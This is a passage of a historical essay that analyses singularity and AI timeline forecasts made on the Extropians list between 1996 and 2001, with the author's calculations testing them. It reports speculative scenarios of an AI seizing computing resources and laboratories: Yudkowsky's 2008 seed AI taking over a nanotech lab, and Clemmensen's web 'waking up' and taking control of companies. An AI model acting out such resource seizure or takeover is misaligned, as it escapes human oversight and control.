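His own circle had not followed the line either. It implies a date of 2018 for forecasts made in 1997, but *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (Porter, 1997), the post that opened the thread two days earlier, gave 2025 or 2035 as the usual projections from Moore's law. As late as September 1998, Yudkowsky's own essay put human equivalence at around 2035.

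### Finney's constant horizon

Finney had noticed a different pattern in the forecasts. As far as he could see, the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years in the future, and AI had been that far away since the 1950s. If H is the constant wait, then

F(t) = t + H

Setting F(t) = t now gives H = 0, which is false if the wait is 20 or 30 years. On a graph, the two lines are parallel, so they never meet.

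Both patterns fit one formula. If forecasters start with a wait of W years and move their date by m years for every year that passes, the date arrives after W/(1 − m) years. With Yudkowsky's value, m = −1, the wait is half as long as first forecast. With m = 0, the original date is correct. With m = ½, the wait is twice as long as first forecast, and with m = 1, the date never arrives. The method depends on m, and Yudkowsky and Finney disagreed about its sign.

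Finney's explanation for the constancy was that people can guess at technology ten years ahead but have no idea beyond twenty, so they put their wonders safely 20 to 30 years away. When the film *2001* came out, he said, a space station, lunar bases, AI and a crewed mission to Jupiter all seemed plausible within about thirty years. *How We're Predicting AI*, a later study of 95 predictions, also reported evidence that forecasters place AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. Michael Lorrey's less cynical explanation was that people can see a certain number of development cycles ahead, so the limit of their foresight moves forward as they do, and those who live through the change never notice a singularity.

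Yudkowsky replied that the old forecasts were "wild optimism, not an extrapolation based on previous rates of progress", and that a date only eleven years away was hardly a safe choice for predicting a wonder. The second point rebuts the suspicion that he was avoiding a test, but it does not give good grounds for the date. Finney granted that 2008 fell outside the usual horizon, but added that few people would find it reasonable.

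The first answer was weaker, because some of the failed forecasts were extrapolations. Finney pointed out that a graph drawn in about 1970 of the greatest speed or height humans had reached would have put people at Jupiter by 2000. He recalled a post in *PREDICTION* by another subscriber, Sullivan (1996), about a 1961 article by the writer G. Harry Stine. Stine graphed the speeds of vehicles over time, found a curve steeper than an exponential, and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speeds by 1982. He used the same method to predict that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan noted that Stine had also foreseen the exponential growth of computing, so the method was not always wrong. He recommended the article especially to people who liked to attach dates to their predictions.

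Lorrey objected that governments had held space travel back by reserving it for themselves and turning against nuclear propulsion. He may have been right, but his explanation hardly makes extrapolation more reliable. Stine's curve failed because of something the graph left out, and Yudkowsky's line, which plotted only dates, left out such causes too.

### Would the hardware keep improving?

Finney also expected computer makers to reach a physical limit within ten years. Silicon's chemistry sets a minimum voltage, and once designers reach it, halving the distance across a component doubles the electric field, which is the voltage divided by the distance. He saw no practical replacement for silicon. He thought computing would follow an S-curve, as sewing machines had, with growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off. He thought performance might end up a few orders of magnitude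 better than in 1997, and he expected biotechnology to be among the exciting fields of 2010.

Yudkowsky began his reply with "Yawn" and listed possible successors, from copper circuits and parallel processing to quantum transistors and nanotechnology. Finney answered that better disk drives, parallel processing and networks do nothing about the limits of a silicon gate, that copper would probably help only modestly, and that the quantum and molecular devices would not be on sale at a competitive price within the decade. He then proposed a test. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two years, it would double five times by 2007, a 32-fold gain that he did not think would happen.

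Others in the thread made a better case for continued growth than Yudkowsky did in his list. In Broderick's extract, Moravec explained that chip engineers tend to be pessimistic because they see the problems of the current technique and give little attention to the alternatives in research laboratories. Those alternatives cannot compete while the old technique is improving, but they take over when it falters. Clemmensen wrote that Moore's law had survived physical limits by moving from one technology to another. Lorrey thought affordable machines with several processors could sustain growth for up to a decade after single processors reached their limit. On this view, an S-curve describes one technology, and the overall trend is a succession of such curves.

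Brian Atkins, who later helped found the Singularity Institute, agreed that hardware could improve for another twenty years. On software, including AI, he sided with Finney, because programs were becoming so complex that progress might keep slowing. He asked whether "super-hardware" could cause a singularity without AI software, or would at least make that software possible to write. This question resembled Hanson's 1996 objection and mattered more for the 2008 date than the dispute about silicon did.

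### Clemmensen's 2006

Clemmensen made his prediction a few weeks after he last revised *Paths to the Singularity*, which describes how people and software would collaborate. The human would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store, retrieve and display information and do the calculations. The computer would present information as a moving picture, like a flight simulator or the game *Doom*, and the human would respond with a joystick and a microphone. Clemmensen thought existing hardware would probably be enough, and that the hard part would be the software that turned data into a meaningful picture. He preferred this route to pure AI because it required no conceptual breakthrough in the study of the mind and each component would be useful on its own.

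Once such a partnership was modestly more inventive than the cleverest human, it would start to rewrite its own software. Clemmensen allowed a few hours for it to make the best use of every computer on the internet, and at most three weeks for it to gain control of companies and have them build new machines. Nearly all of the ten years was therefore for writing the first version of the software, and he gave no estimate of how long that would take. He suggested that an initial project might list the possible approaches and assign time and effort to each. A dated forecast requires such a list, but he was proposing it as future work. He later called the date arbitrary.

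In January 2002, Clemmensen described two models of the singularity. In the exponential model, change builds on itself and most people see no clear evidence of the singularity until shortly before it happens. For example, a capability that doubles every eighteen months and reaches the critical level in 2006 would be at 1 per cent of that level in 1996, when an observer could easily dismiss it. It would reach 10 per cent in 2001 and 40 per cent in 2004.

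That explains why a singularity due in 2006 might have been hard to see in 1996. But one due in 2026 would also have been hard to see, since the capability in 1996 would have been a millionth of the critical level. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of the capability and a figure for the critical level, and Clemmensen specified neither. When a subscriber accused believers of mysticism in 1997, Clemmensen asked what was mystical about "a straight extrapolation of Moore's law". Extrapolating the law gives an amount of computing power for 2006 but doesn't show that this amount is enough for a singularity.

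Clemmensen also made a generous estimate of how much computing power would grow. In July 1998, he wrote that twenty years of Moore's law would bring another factor of a million, which requires power to double every year. Doubling every eighteen months gives a factor of about 10,000, and doubling every two years gives about 1,000.

His other model, which he had already described in October 1997, was a "phase change". Pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a slight disturbance turns it to ice at once. Clemmensen maintained that the web had, or would soon have, enough hardware for a superhuman intelligence. Someone would write the right software, and the web would wake up and take over. In the 2002 version, the breakthrough needed gets smaller as computing power grows, until an individual or small group can make it without warning. The 1996 paper had recommended human–computer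 collaboration because it required no conceptual breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with this model unless the breakthrough is just clever software engineering.

The phase change is the more interesting model because it connects the hardware trend to the chance of a discovery. But it gives a date only with estimates of how likely the discovery is now and how quickly that likelihood grows. The table starts from an assumed annual chance of discovery in 1996, which then doubles either every two years, in step with computing power, or every ten years.

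| Chance per year in 1996 | Chance by 2006, doubling every two years | Even chance reached, doubling every two years | Even chance reached, doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 2005 | 2021 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2012 | 2052 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2018 | 2085 |

Clemmensen's date fits the top row with the faster growth, but he gave no reason in his posts to prefer that case over the others. A physicist knows the freezing point of water and can measure its temperature, but nobody knew how much computing power the web needed to reach its "freezing point", or whether it had already passed that level.

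### One breakthrough or many: October 1998

On the list in October 1998, Yudkowsky predicted that nothing recognisably mortal would remain in the solar system by 2050 at the latest, barring a war that destroyed civilisation. Another subscriber, E. Shaun Russell, asked for tangible evidence. Yudkowsky replied on 25 October that several relevant technologies already existed in primitive form: brain implants that communicate with computers, collaborative filtering (software that recommends things by comparing people's tastes), quantum computing, manipulation of single atoms and the enhancement of intelligence through neurology. He added that the computers on the internet already had enough combined power to match a human brain. He described most of this as being at the "vacuum-tube stage", but thought that getting from there to the singularity would take only predictable miniaturisation and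 known research.

He drew three dates from the list. All these lines of research, projected forward, would "intersect in and about 2025", which he considered the easiest date to defend. If just one breakthrough was enough, which he found quite plausible, the singularity could come by 2005. By 2050 the world would be "supersaturated", with a thousand times human processing power on every desktop, home neurosurgery kits and desktop printers that work atom by atom. He called that scenario ludicrous because the singularity or some catastrophe would have happened long before.

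Part of the 2050 scenario follows from Moravec's forecast. If a personal computer matches a human brain in 2030 and doubles in power every two years, it will be a thousand times as powerful by 2050. The other items aren't based on a calculation like this. Yudkowsky also described the internet reaching a quadrillion times human power. At a thousand brains per desktop, that would take a trillion desktops, or about a hundred for every person alive.

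It is harder to say what happens in 2025. Progress in brain implants and progress in quantum computers can't be plotted as two lines that cross, because they have no common scale. Yudkowsky seems to have meant that many technologies capable of causing a singularity would mature at about the same time, and that progress in each would speed up the others. Having several routes does make a singularity more likely. If six technologies each have a 20 per cent chance of producing one by 2025, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is 26 per cent.

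The assumption that the six routes are independent is doubtful. Quantum computers, faster networks and atom-sized components all supply computing power, which is of little use for building a superintelligence if nobody knows how to program one. In that case these routes would fail together, and having six would be little better than having one. This is less of a problem for implants and neurological enhancement, which start from a brain that already works, but researchers would still have to learn how to improve it.

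The hope for 2005 owed much to molecular nanotechnology. Porter had argued in 1997 that its arrival would invalidate any date based on Moore's law, because that law describes semiconductors. He had studied Drexler's textbook and visited Zyvex, a Dallas company trying to build one of Drexler's self-copying machines, or assemblers. Afterwards he could imagine a simple assembler by 2005 or even 2000. Computers made of sliding molecular rods would then have the capability that Moore's law projected for the late 2010s. Randall Randall, answering Russell a few hours before Yudkowsky did, thought nanotechnology was the only technology required and put it 5 to 20 years away. He noted that the people who knew most about it expected it soonest, and cited Zyvex's own figure of 5 to 10 years. A company's estimate of when its own product will be ready is weak evidence, and everyone in these exchanges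 who cited Zyvex already expected the technology soon.

By Porter's own figures, a single molecular computer would still fall short. Going from the late 2010s to 2025 takes another three or four doublings, and going to 2035 takes eight or nine, a factor of up to several hundred. A self-copying assembler could make up the difference by producing computers in huge numbers, but it would not write their software.

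### From "any day" to "soon"

The claim that the singularity could happen any day is compatible with almost any probability. At a constant chance of 1 per cent a year, it could happen tomorrow, but the chance of it happening within ten years is less than 10 per cent, and it takes 69 years to reach an even chance. For the singularity to be more likely than not within ten years, the chance would have to be about 6.7 per cent a year. Yudkowsky's reasons for "any day" do not help to choose between these figures, because they depend on knowing how to do the programming, which is nearly all of the difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that the web was powerful enough to wake up if people knew how to program it, and that he could almost certainly do the necessary programming on the computer in front of him, "if I knew how".

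The years that had already passed without a singularity were some evidence about its annual probability. Yudkowsky thought that, for all anyone knew at the time, the singularity could have happened when Douglas Lenat first ran his self-modifying program Eurisko, around 1980. If it had been possible for fifteen years, the chance of it not happening in that time would be 4 per cent at an annual probability of 20 per cent, and 35 per cent at 6.7 per cent. Its absence is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure and only slight evidence against the lower. Someone who thinks the odds improve with computing power can give the early years even less weight.

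The same issue came up again on the list in October 2000. Andrew Lias wrote that the singularity might happen by 2020, in 2520, or even tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded, and that it was foolish to insist on a date. Leitl replied that this was too harsh, because people could surely assign probabilities, and tomorrow was extremely unlikely. Lias agreed and admitted that he had private guesses, but he worried that people who tie their warnings to a date lose credibility when it passes, like preachers who announce the day of the Rapture.

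Yudkowsky himself usually distinguished what was possible from what was probable. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a 95 per cent chance that life as people knew it would end between 2005 and 2040, and a two-thirds chance that it would end between 2010 and 2025. If the remaining probability is split evenly between early and late, he gave the event about one chance in forty before 2005 and one in six before 2010. The year 2008, which had been his most probable date twenty months earlier, now fell outside the two-thirds range.

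Yudkowsky was less cautious about 2025 as an outer limit. In the 1997 post, he wrote that the singularity would occur by then because 2025 is "well into the 22nd century, in inflation-adjusted 1974 years". The joke implies that the 51 years from 1974 to 2025 would contain at least 126 years of progress at the 1974 pace, so progress would have to average about two and a half times that pace. If it sped up exponentially, its rate would have to double about every 22 years. Yudkowsky did not say how he measured progress, or why that much would be enough to bring about the singularity.

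### The odds once the money arrives

In the same post, Yudkowsky expected several years to pass before "Big Money" started pouring into singularity development. After that, he would give odds of 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds, that the singularity or "worlddeath" would occur within two years. At a constant rate, this is a 42 per cent chance in each year, with an even chance reached after about fifteen months. He did not give separate probabilities for the singularity and the destruction of the world.

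These odds assume that money was the main thing missing and that the remaining research would go quickly once funded. Less than a year later, Yudkowsky said he would need five years, even with a Manhattan Project. The 1997 odds fit his date of 2008 if the investment began in about 2006. He named no sum and did not say what work would count as singularity development, so it is unclear when the two years would start.

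## What other Extropians expected

Clemmensen's 2006 and Yudkowsky's 2008 were early even by the standards of the Extropians list, where other members who gave dates usually chose the 2020s or later. The archive contains no count of opinions, so the number of subscribers who held each view is unknown. *The Politics of Transhumanism* puts the subscribers to the list and its offshoots in the thousands, but the same dozen or so names recur in the arguments about dates. Members who posted a date were probably more confident about the timing than those who didn't.

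The members who posted also read one another's posts. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found that about 70 per cent of the individual AI forecasts it had collected came from three categories of people, one of them a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who don't know one another.

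In July 2001, one subscriber dismissed the idea that the singularity would take until 2030 and told everyone under forty that they had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. Another thought this was implausibly absolute and starting to look like faith in technology. He said the trial and error needed to get the technology working would take time.

### Nanotechnology and uploading

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when advances such as indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids would arrive. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2023) introduces an essay that looks back at their answers. Drexler's answers received the lowest grade. He had expected complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds (copied from brains into computers) by 2026,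 but none of these had arrived by December of that year.

These misses are correlated. Drexler expected molecular machines to repair frozen bodies, and the same machines would make it much easier to scan a brain in enough detail to copy it. If he was wrong about the machines, he was likely to be wrong about the rest. Scoring forecasts against a single cut-off year also fails to distinguish one that comes true ten years late from one that never comes true. If everything on Drexler's list arrived by the mid-2050s, he would have been wrong about the wait by a factor of two. He had done much better with computer networks. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, and the web appeared on schedule.

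*future history* (2002), a web page, collects other predictions from the period. In a 1995 message, Jerome Rosen wrote that optimists expected the first assemblers in ten years, and that seven years earlier Drexler had said 30 to 40 years. In 1997 Joseph Strout expected researchers to upload single neurons by 2005. Even if they then doubled the number every year, they would not reach a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons until about 2042.

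| Forecaster | Year made | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as recalled by Rosen | 1988 | First assemblers | 2018–2028 |
| Optimists, according to Rosen | 1995 | First assemblers | About 2005 |
| Drexler | 1995 | Complete assemblers, uploaded minds | By 2026 |
| Strout | 1997 | Uploading of single neurons | 2005 |
| Zyvex, as reported by Randall | 1998 | An assembler | 2003–2008 |
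| Randall | 1998 | Nanotechnology | 2003–2018 |

Randall's remark that the best-informed people expected nanotechnology soonest was true of Zyvex, but Drexler allowed far longer than either Zyvex or Randall did.

In October 2005 Hanson sent the list's successor a message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He asked whether members overestimated technical change because they took an "inside view", imagining the particular process that would produce an innovation, instead of an "outside view", based on how long similar innovations had taken. He drew the distinction from an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An engineer planning an assembler can estimate the time needed for each step he knows about, but can't include the steps he hasn't thought of. The same applies to Yudkowsky's five-year estimate for building an AI with a Manhattan Project.

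### What the 1998 discussion of Vinge said about timing

In the discussion that Hanson organised in September 1998, Broderick gave the clearest date. He wrote that a number of scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He added that it would not happen within the next decade, which ruled out Clemmensen's date and very nearly ruled out Yudkowsky's 2008. He also regretted that the timing fell so close to the dates proposed by believers in religious prophecy.

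Vinge was less definite than he had been in 1993. He now wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years". He called betting on the outcome foolish but ranked the possibilities anyway, without giving percentages. He thought a very sudden takeoff arising from networks of many small processors was most likely. The second most likely was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Amplification of human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of society and its machines into a kind of superorganism. Clemmensen's predicted date of 2006 relied on amplification, which Vinge had thought the easiest route five years earlier but now considered less likely than no singularity.

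Bostrom gave intervals between events but no date for the first one. If nanotechnology came first, it would supply more than enough hardware, and he guessed researchers would then find the software fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved very hard, uploaded people running at high speed might be the first superintelligences. If uploading was impossible too, the singularity would have to wait. His forecast was more careful than most of the dated claims because it treated hardware and software as separate problems.

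Hanson was more interested in how fast things would move once superhuman machines existed. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the previous hundred years without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

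Finney suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made much difference. If their total power kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and with good enough methods, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow a millionfold. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was the right measure, it would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney also thought laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had long been the case, with the rate of absorption limiting growth.

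A threshold would explain why a century of faster computers had raised growth so little, but it did not provide a date, and neither did the freezing point in Clemmensen's phase-change model.

Hanson gave up on the discussion after Vinge's reply. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come but would not elaborate on or defend them. He said much the same of Drexler, who had expressed dramatic opinions about the arrival of nanotechnology in private but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public. Hanson had already observed that many people on the list expected big, fast change, but that few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it.

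Extropians also disagreed about whether the singularity was still in the future. Damien Sullivan argued that in one sense it had already happened, because companies already do things no single mind can grasp, such as designing a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought the gentle version had occurred centuries ago. Mitchell Porter said he had settled the disputed questions by flipping a coin, with the result that superintelligence was possible within decades.

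### Kathryn Aegis asks for predictions

In October 1998 Kathryn Aegis asked the list for quick predictions about the year 3000, which she wanted to compare with her own opinion. This was the closest the members came to a poll in these exchanges. She assumed that most people would by then have the means to become transhuman, and asked whether the first posthumans would exist, how many there would be and in what form. Members could answer yes to the first question whether they expected the singularity in 2006 or in 2600.

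Bostrom (1998) described what form posthumans might take but gave no date. He thought there might be only one posthuman at the highest level, a "singleton", which might contain vast numbers of minds. It would turn most of the matter it controlled into computing material, or into probes sent out to collect more matter.

Clemmensen sorted futurists by how long they thought people would take to augment themselves with technology while remaining essentially human. Radicals said ten years, moderates thirty and conservatives a hundred, or 2008, 2028 and 2098 counting from 1998. "Mystics" said it could never happen. Clemmensen expected augmented people to improve themselves into something superintelligent almost at once, so these years can also be read as dates for the singularity. He himself expected it in less than eight years, sooner than the radicals did. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 was close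 to the moderate estimate.

Clemmensen did not say how many futurists belonged in each group. His scale also had no group for those who thought the engineering might take several centuries or who doubted on technical grounds that it could be done.

Russell described himself as a realist and said that the evidence he was asking for would probably convince him. Randall pointed to nanotechnology and claimed that posthumans could exist within weeks of the first self-copying assembler. He said that one of the researchers would be uploaded within days, and that the copy would then speed up by a factor of at least a hundred, enough to live through a year in less than four days.

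Another member, Dan, presumably Clemmensen, replied that copying machines would not produce posthumans unless they also provided a massive increase in computing power, and through it in intelligence. He thought strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's, would be enough even if nanotechnology proved impossible. Randall was unsure about that. He thought an AI would have to be far more intelligent than people before it could improve itself in cycles of weeks or months, and that the kind of system brains use might not scale up. His only evidence for this limit was that humans go insane and other animals, as far as he knew, do not. He admitted he was rambling.

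Randall and Clemmensen also set different standards. Randall's posthuman had only to be recognisably more than human, while Clemmensen meant a superintelligence whose abilities and motives people could no longer understand. Randall's forecast of 5 to 20 years was therefore easier to meet than Clemmensen's of ten, though both are among the more optimistic.

### Dates and the reputation of AI

The main objection to naming a year came from Lias in October 2000. He agreed with another member that long-range predictions nearly always fail, but said they can be too cautious as well as too optimistic. Science fiction writers had expected colonies on the Moon by 2000, and none had imagined a small computer. He worried more about the damage done by confident dates. He said researchers in strong AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves by predicting when it would arrive, and many outsiders now considered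 the whole field a joke, whatever the merits of a particular line of research.

An early form of Moravec's method had already come up on the list, in Gregory Sullivan's 1996 post about Stine's failed extrapolations. Sullivan noted that in 1961 Stine had expected a computer to have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970, and had asked whether such machines would think. Stine estimated that the brain had four billion circuits, a figure Sullivan called pure guesswork.

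The history of AI only partly supports Lias. Open Philanthropy found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate it because of a few famous predictions. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about selling expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. So the embarrassment over strong AI came mainly from one period, and by the 1990s most experts had become cautious about predicting when it would arrive.

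Leitl sympathised with Lias. He quoted an essay about companies that sold products for Lisp, the programming language most AI work then used. According to the essay, AI promoters had raised expectations of expert systems too high, and customers often blamed the Lisp companies when the products disappointed. Those promises were about products, not the arrival of strong AI, but the case is an example of a forecaster's overconfidence harming other people.

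Leitl still thought Lias went too far in refusing to estimate a date. Although Leitl was one of the list's hardware pessimists in 1996, he thought the singularity was most likely to happen around 2020 or slightly after, barring a major war, an asteroid or some other disaster. He said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050.

Giving a probability curve partly addresses Lias's point. Someone who says "2006 at the latest" is wrong in 2007, while Leitl allowed for thirty more years after the curve's peak and named a year that would count against the estimate. But the curve helps a forecaster's reputation only if readers remember all of it, and they can easily repeat the peak as if it were the predicted date.

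### Forecasting past the singularity

Clemmensen thought people could forecast the singularity but almost nothing after it. Hanson disputed this in July 1998 by comparing himself with an ancestor in 1898. He argued that if the two would assign different probabilities to future events, and he was rational, his own forecasts should be better because he knew what had been learned since. This would be true even if he considered a wider range of outcomes than his ancestor had.

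Clemmensen agreed but thought the improvement was worth very little. He used Mark Twain as the ancestor. Twain would have assigned probabilities only to human futures, but Clemmensen and Leitl thought people had essentially no way to choose among the physically possible futures after a superintelligence. Twain might even be right by accident, if a superintelligence liked him and decided to bring about his vision of the future.

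Three days later Hanson offered one of his own papers, which made mathematical predictions about life after the singularity, as an example of what could be done. Clemmensen objected that the paper assumed there would be many superintelligences that wanted to expand. He said a superintelligence might learn by introspection that all of its kind would prefer to merge. Hanson also argued that experts in banking or art already know things that apply to later banking or art, and that knowledge of the future increases gradually, with no horizon beyond which people know nothing. Clemmensen replied that a lone superintelligence would have no use for banks, and that its art might be as foreign to humans as human art is to chimpanzees. He thought the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was highly probable.

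Clemmensen was right that Hanson's predictions depended on those assumptions. But the fact that an assumption might be false does not make all possible futures equally likely. Equal probabilities also depend on how the futures are divided up. A single superintelligence gets a probability of one half if the only other case is several superintelligences, but one tenth if every number from one to ten is a separate case.

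Clemmensen soon broke his own rule. In October he told Aegis that there would be exactly one posthuman, able to reorganise all the matter in the solar system. He was unsure only whether it would finish by 3000, which depended partly on whether it was willing to use the energy needed to cool the Sun quickly.

### Sandberg's warning about passivity

Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist on the list, complained in a passage Broderick quoted in 1998 that many discussions ended with the statement that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He thought this kind of talk did practical harm, because people who saw the event as all-powerful and inevitable came to feel helpless. Bostrom made the related point in Hanson's discussion that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has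 a reason to try to make it turn out well.

Sandberg had first raised the danger in December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", warning that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled answering that the singularity freed people from worrying about the far future and let them concentrate on what was near. He found it incredible that anyone could read about it and then sit back and wait.

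In August 1997 Yudkowsky reported that a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and said that perhaps he would retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether the work wasn't useful now, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring about the singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire.

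His first reaction was reasonable if he believed the date. Suppose a breeding project takes five years and its results are then useful for thirty. If it starts in 1997 and the singularity comes in 2008, the results are useful for only six years. If the singularity comes in 2025, they are useful for twenty-three. An early date discourages long projects much more than a late one does, though six years of cheaper food may still justify the work.

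Yudkowsky conceded the point to Sandberg. He admitted he could not really say what had happened or how to prevent it, and asked others on the list how to present the singularity so that other readers would not draw the same conclusion.

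## The target dates of 1999 to 2001

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two documents that gave readers work to do, which answered Sandberg's worry about passivity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) changed the meaning of "singularitarian". An earlier definition, written by someone else, covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a singularitarian also had to act to make one more likely. He saw the singularity as an event that people bring about, unlike destiny, which arrives whatever anyone does.

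In the second document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky turned the date into a deadline. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. His target of 2010, or preferably 2005, was the probable deadline for finishing a seed AI before more destructive technologies arrived, and "not the most likely date" for one.

Yudkowsky had posted a lighter version of the plan to the Extropians eleven weeks earlier. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave his "hoped-for timeline", in which nothing much happens until 2007. The Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, then asks to use the planet's spare computing power for one day. Its seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008 and is rewriting itself by nine in the morning, Eastern time. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement,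 and at two in the afternoon the singularity occurs, with "No time to panic." The hundred months in the thread's title ran out in February 2008, so Yudkowsky may have chosen the year to fit the thread more than from any estimate. By the time he published the plan, he had dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet, because it would attract regulation and protest.

### CRNS dates

To work out how soon the AI had to be ready, Yudkowsky used CRNS dates, which assume the present pace of work and no other transforming technology. He listed them in an appendix to the plan:

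| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012 as the 50 per cent point, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that raise intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| People with brains enhanced in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

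He described the figures as his own best guesses and said he might explain them on a separate page some day. He did explain the one for nanotechnology, starting from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015. By interpolating between experts' guesses and allowing for progress since 1995, he arrived at a 50 per cent chance by 2012. He gave a 65 per cent chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015, and a 95 per cent chance between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments.

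Yudkowsky used CRNS dates to compare how far away the technologies were and work out which was likely to come first. The dates do not form a timetable. His date for AI, for example, assumes that researchers have no computers built with nanotechnology. His own curve gave nanotechnology about a 97 per cent chance of arriving by 2020, so this assumption would almost certainly fail.

### The race with nanotechnology

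His argument for the target has five steps:

1. Nanotechnology will probably arrive by about 2010.
2. A war with nuclear or nanotechnological weapons will soon follow. It will probably kill most people and may wipe out all life in the solar system.
3. A superintelligence that already existed could prevent this.
4. At the present pace AI will arrive in 2020, which is ten years too late.
5. AI is easier to speed up than the alternatives. Uploading is thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to hurry.

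In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI would become superhuman, and he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. He forecast that the war would come first if nobody intervened. To avoid it, he thought people had to develop superhuman AI by 2010, about ten years ahead of his estimate.

His probabilities for nanotechnology show why he preferred 2005. The table gives the chance that nanotechnology has not arrived when the AI is finished. The calculation assumes that the probability outside each of his ranges splits evenly between early and late, and that probability accumulates steadily between the years he named. The last column moves the whole curve two years earlier to match his revised midpoint.

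| AI finished in | Chance of beating nanotechnology, midpoint 2012 | Chance of beating nanotechnology, midpoint 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 89% | 83% |
| 2010 | 63% | 50% |
| 2015 | 18% | 12% |
| 2020 | 3% | Under 3% |

With the revised midpoint, a project that finished on target in 2010 had only an even chance of being in time. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic elsewhere in the plan, writing that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 but that the deadline was starting to look closer to 2005. He called meeting that date "not impossible" but "damned tenuous".

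The second step has the least support. Yudkowsky admitted he found it hard to picture how the world would descend into war. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He argued mainly by comparison with nuclear weapons, which he thought had built-in limitations that made war unlikely. He thought nanotechnological weapons lacked these limitations. He expected powerful organisations to develop military uses as fast as they could and then turn to blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to seize control of the technology. This is a reason to expect danger, but it doesn't address how much time would pass between the first assembler and the first usable weapon. A gap of ten years would have moved the deadline from 2010 to 2020, when he expected AI anyway.

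Nanotechnology would also have made AI easier to build. Yudkowsky thought that one of its first products would be very powerful computers, which might run a "brute-force" seed AI. This program would compensate for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done when it beat Garry Kasparov. If programmers designed it in advance, the singularity could follow nanotechnology after little more than the time needed to build the computers. He thought designing it in advance was the most effective precaution against nanotechnology coming first. The arrival of nanotechnology would then start a second race, between the weapons and the new computers, and he didn't estimate which would win.

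The deadline also depends on whether AI or the first assemblers would arrive first, and both dates were uncertain. If Drexler's 1988 estimate of 2018 to 2028 for the first assemblers was right, AI would probably have come first without any special effort. Yudkowsky based his argument for haste on a more recent and more optimistic estimate, which he then moved earlier.

Yudkowsky might have considered delaying nanotechnology as well as speeding up AI, but his general rules for influencing the future gave him little hope of delaying it. One rule was to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you fear. Another, which he credited to Clemmensen and shortened to "Don't meddle," was that modest changes to the political and economic system would hardly affect the date of the singularity, while radical changes would probably delay it by causing upheaval.

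He also had a reason to aim for a date he thought he would probably miss. He wrote that the choice between actions should depend on how much each one shifts the probabilities of possible futures, and how much better one future is than another. If the alternative is extinction, raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent is worth a great deal of effort, even though the project will still probably fail. A target chosen this way is very weak evidence of when he expected the event to happen.

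### Why Yudkowsky thought AI could be hurried

The plan depended on bringing AI forward by ten or fifteen years. Yudkowsky modeled this on the World Wide Web, where a small group had designed the core technology and millions of other people had supplied the content. He believed a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted to share out the work. Volunteers would develop the basic AI architecture as open-source software, which anyone can read, use and improve, as they had done with the Linux operating system.

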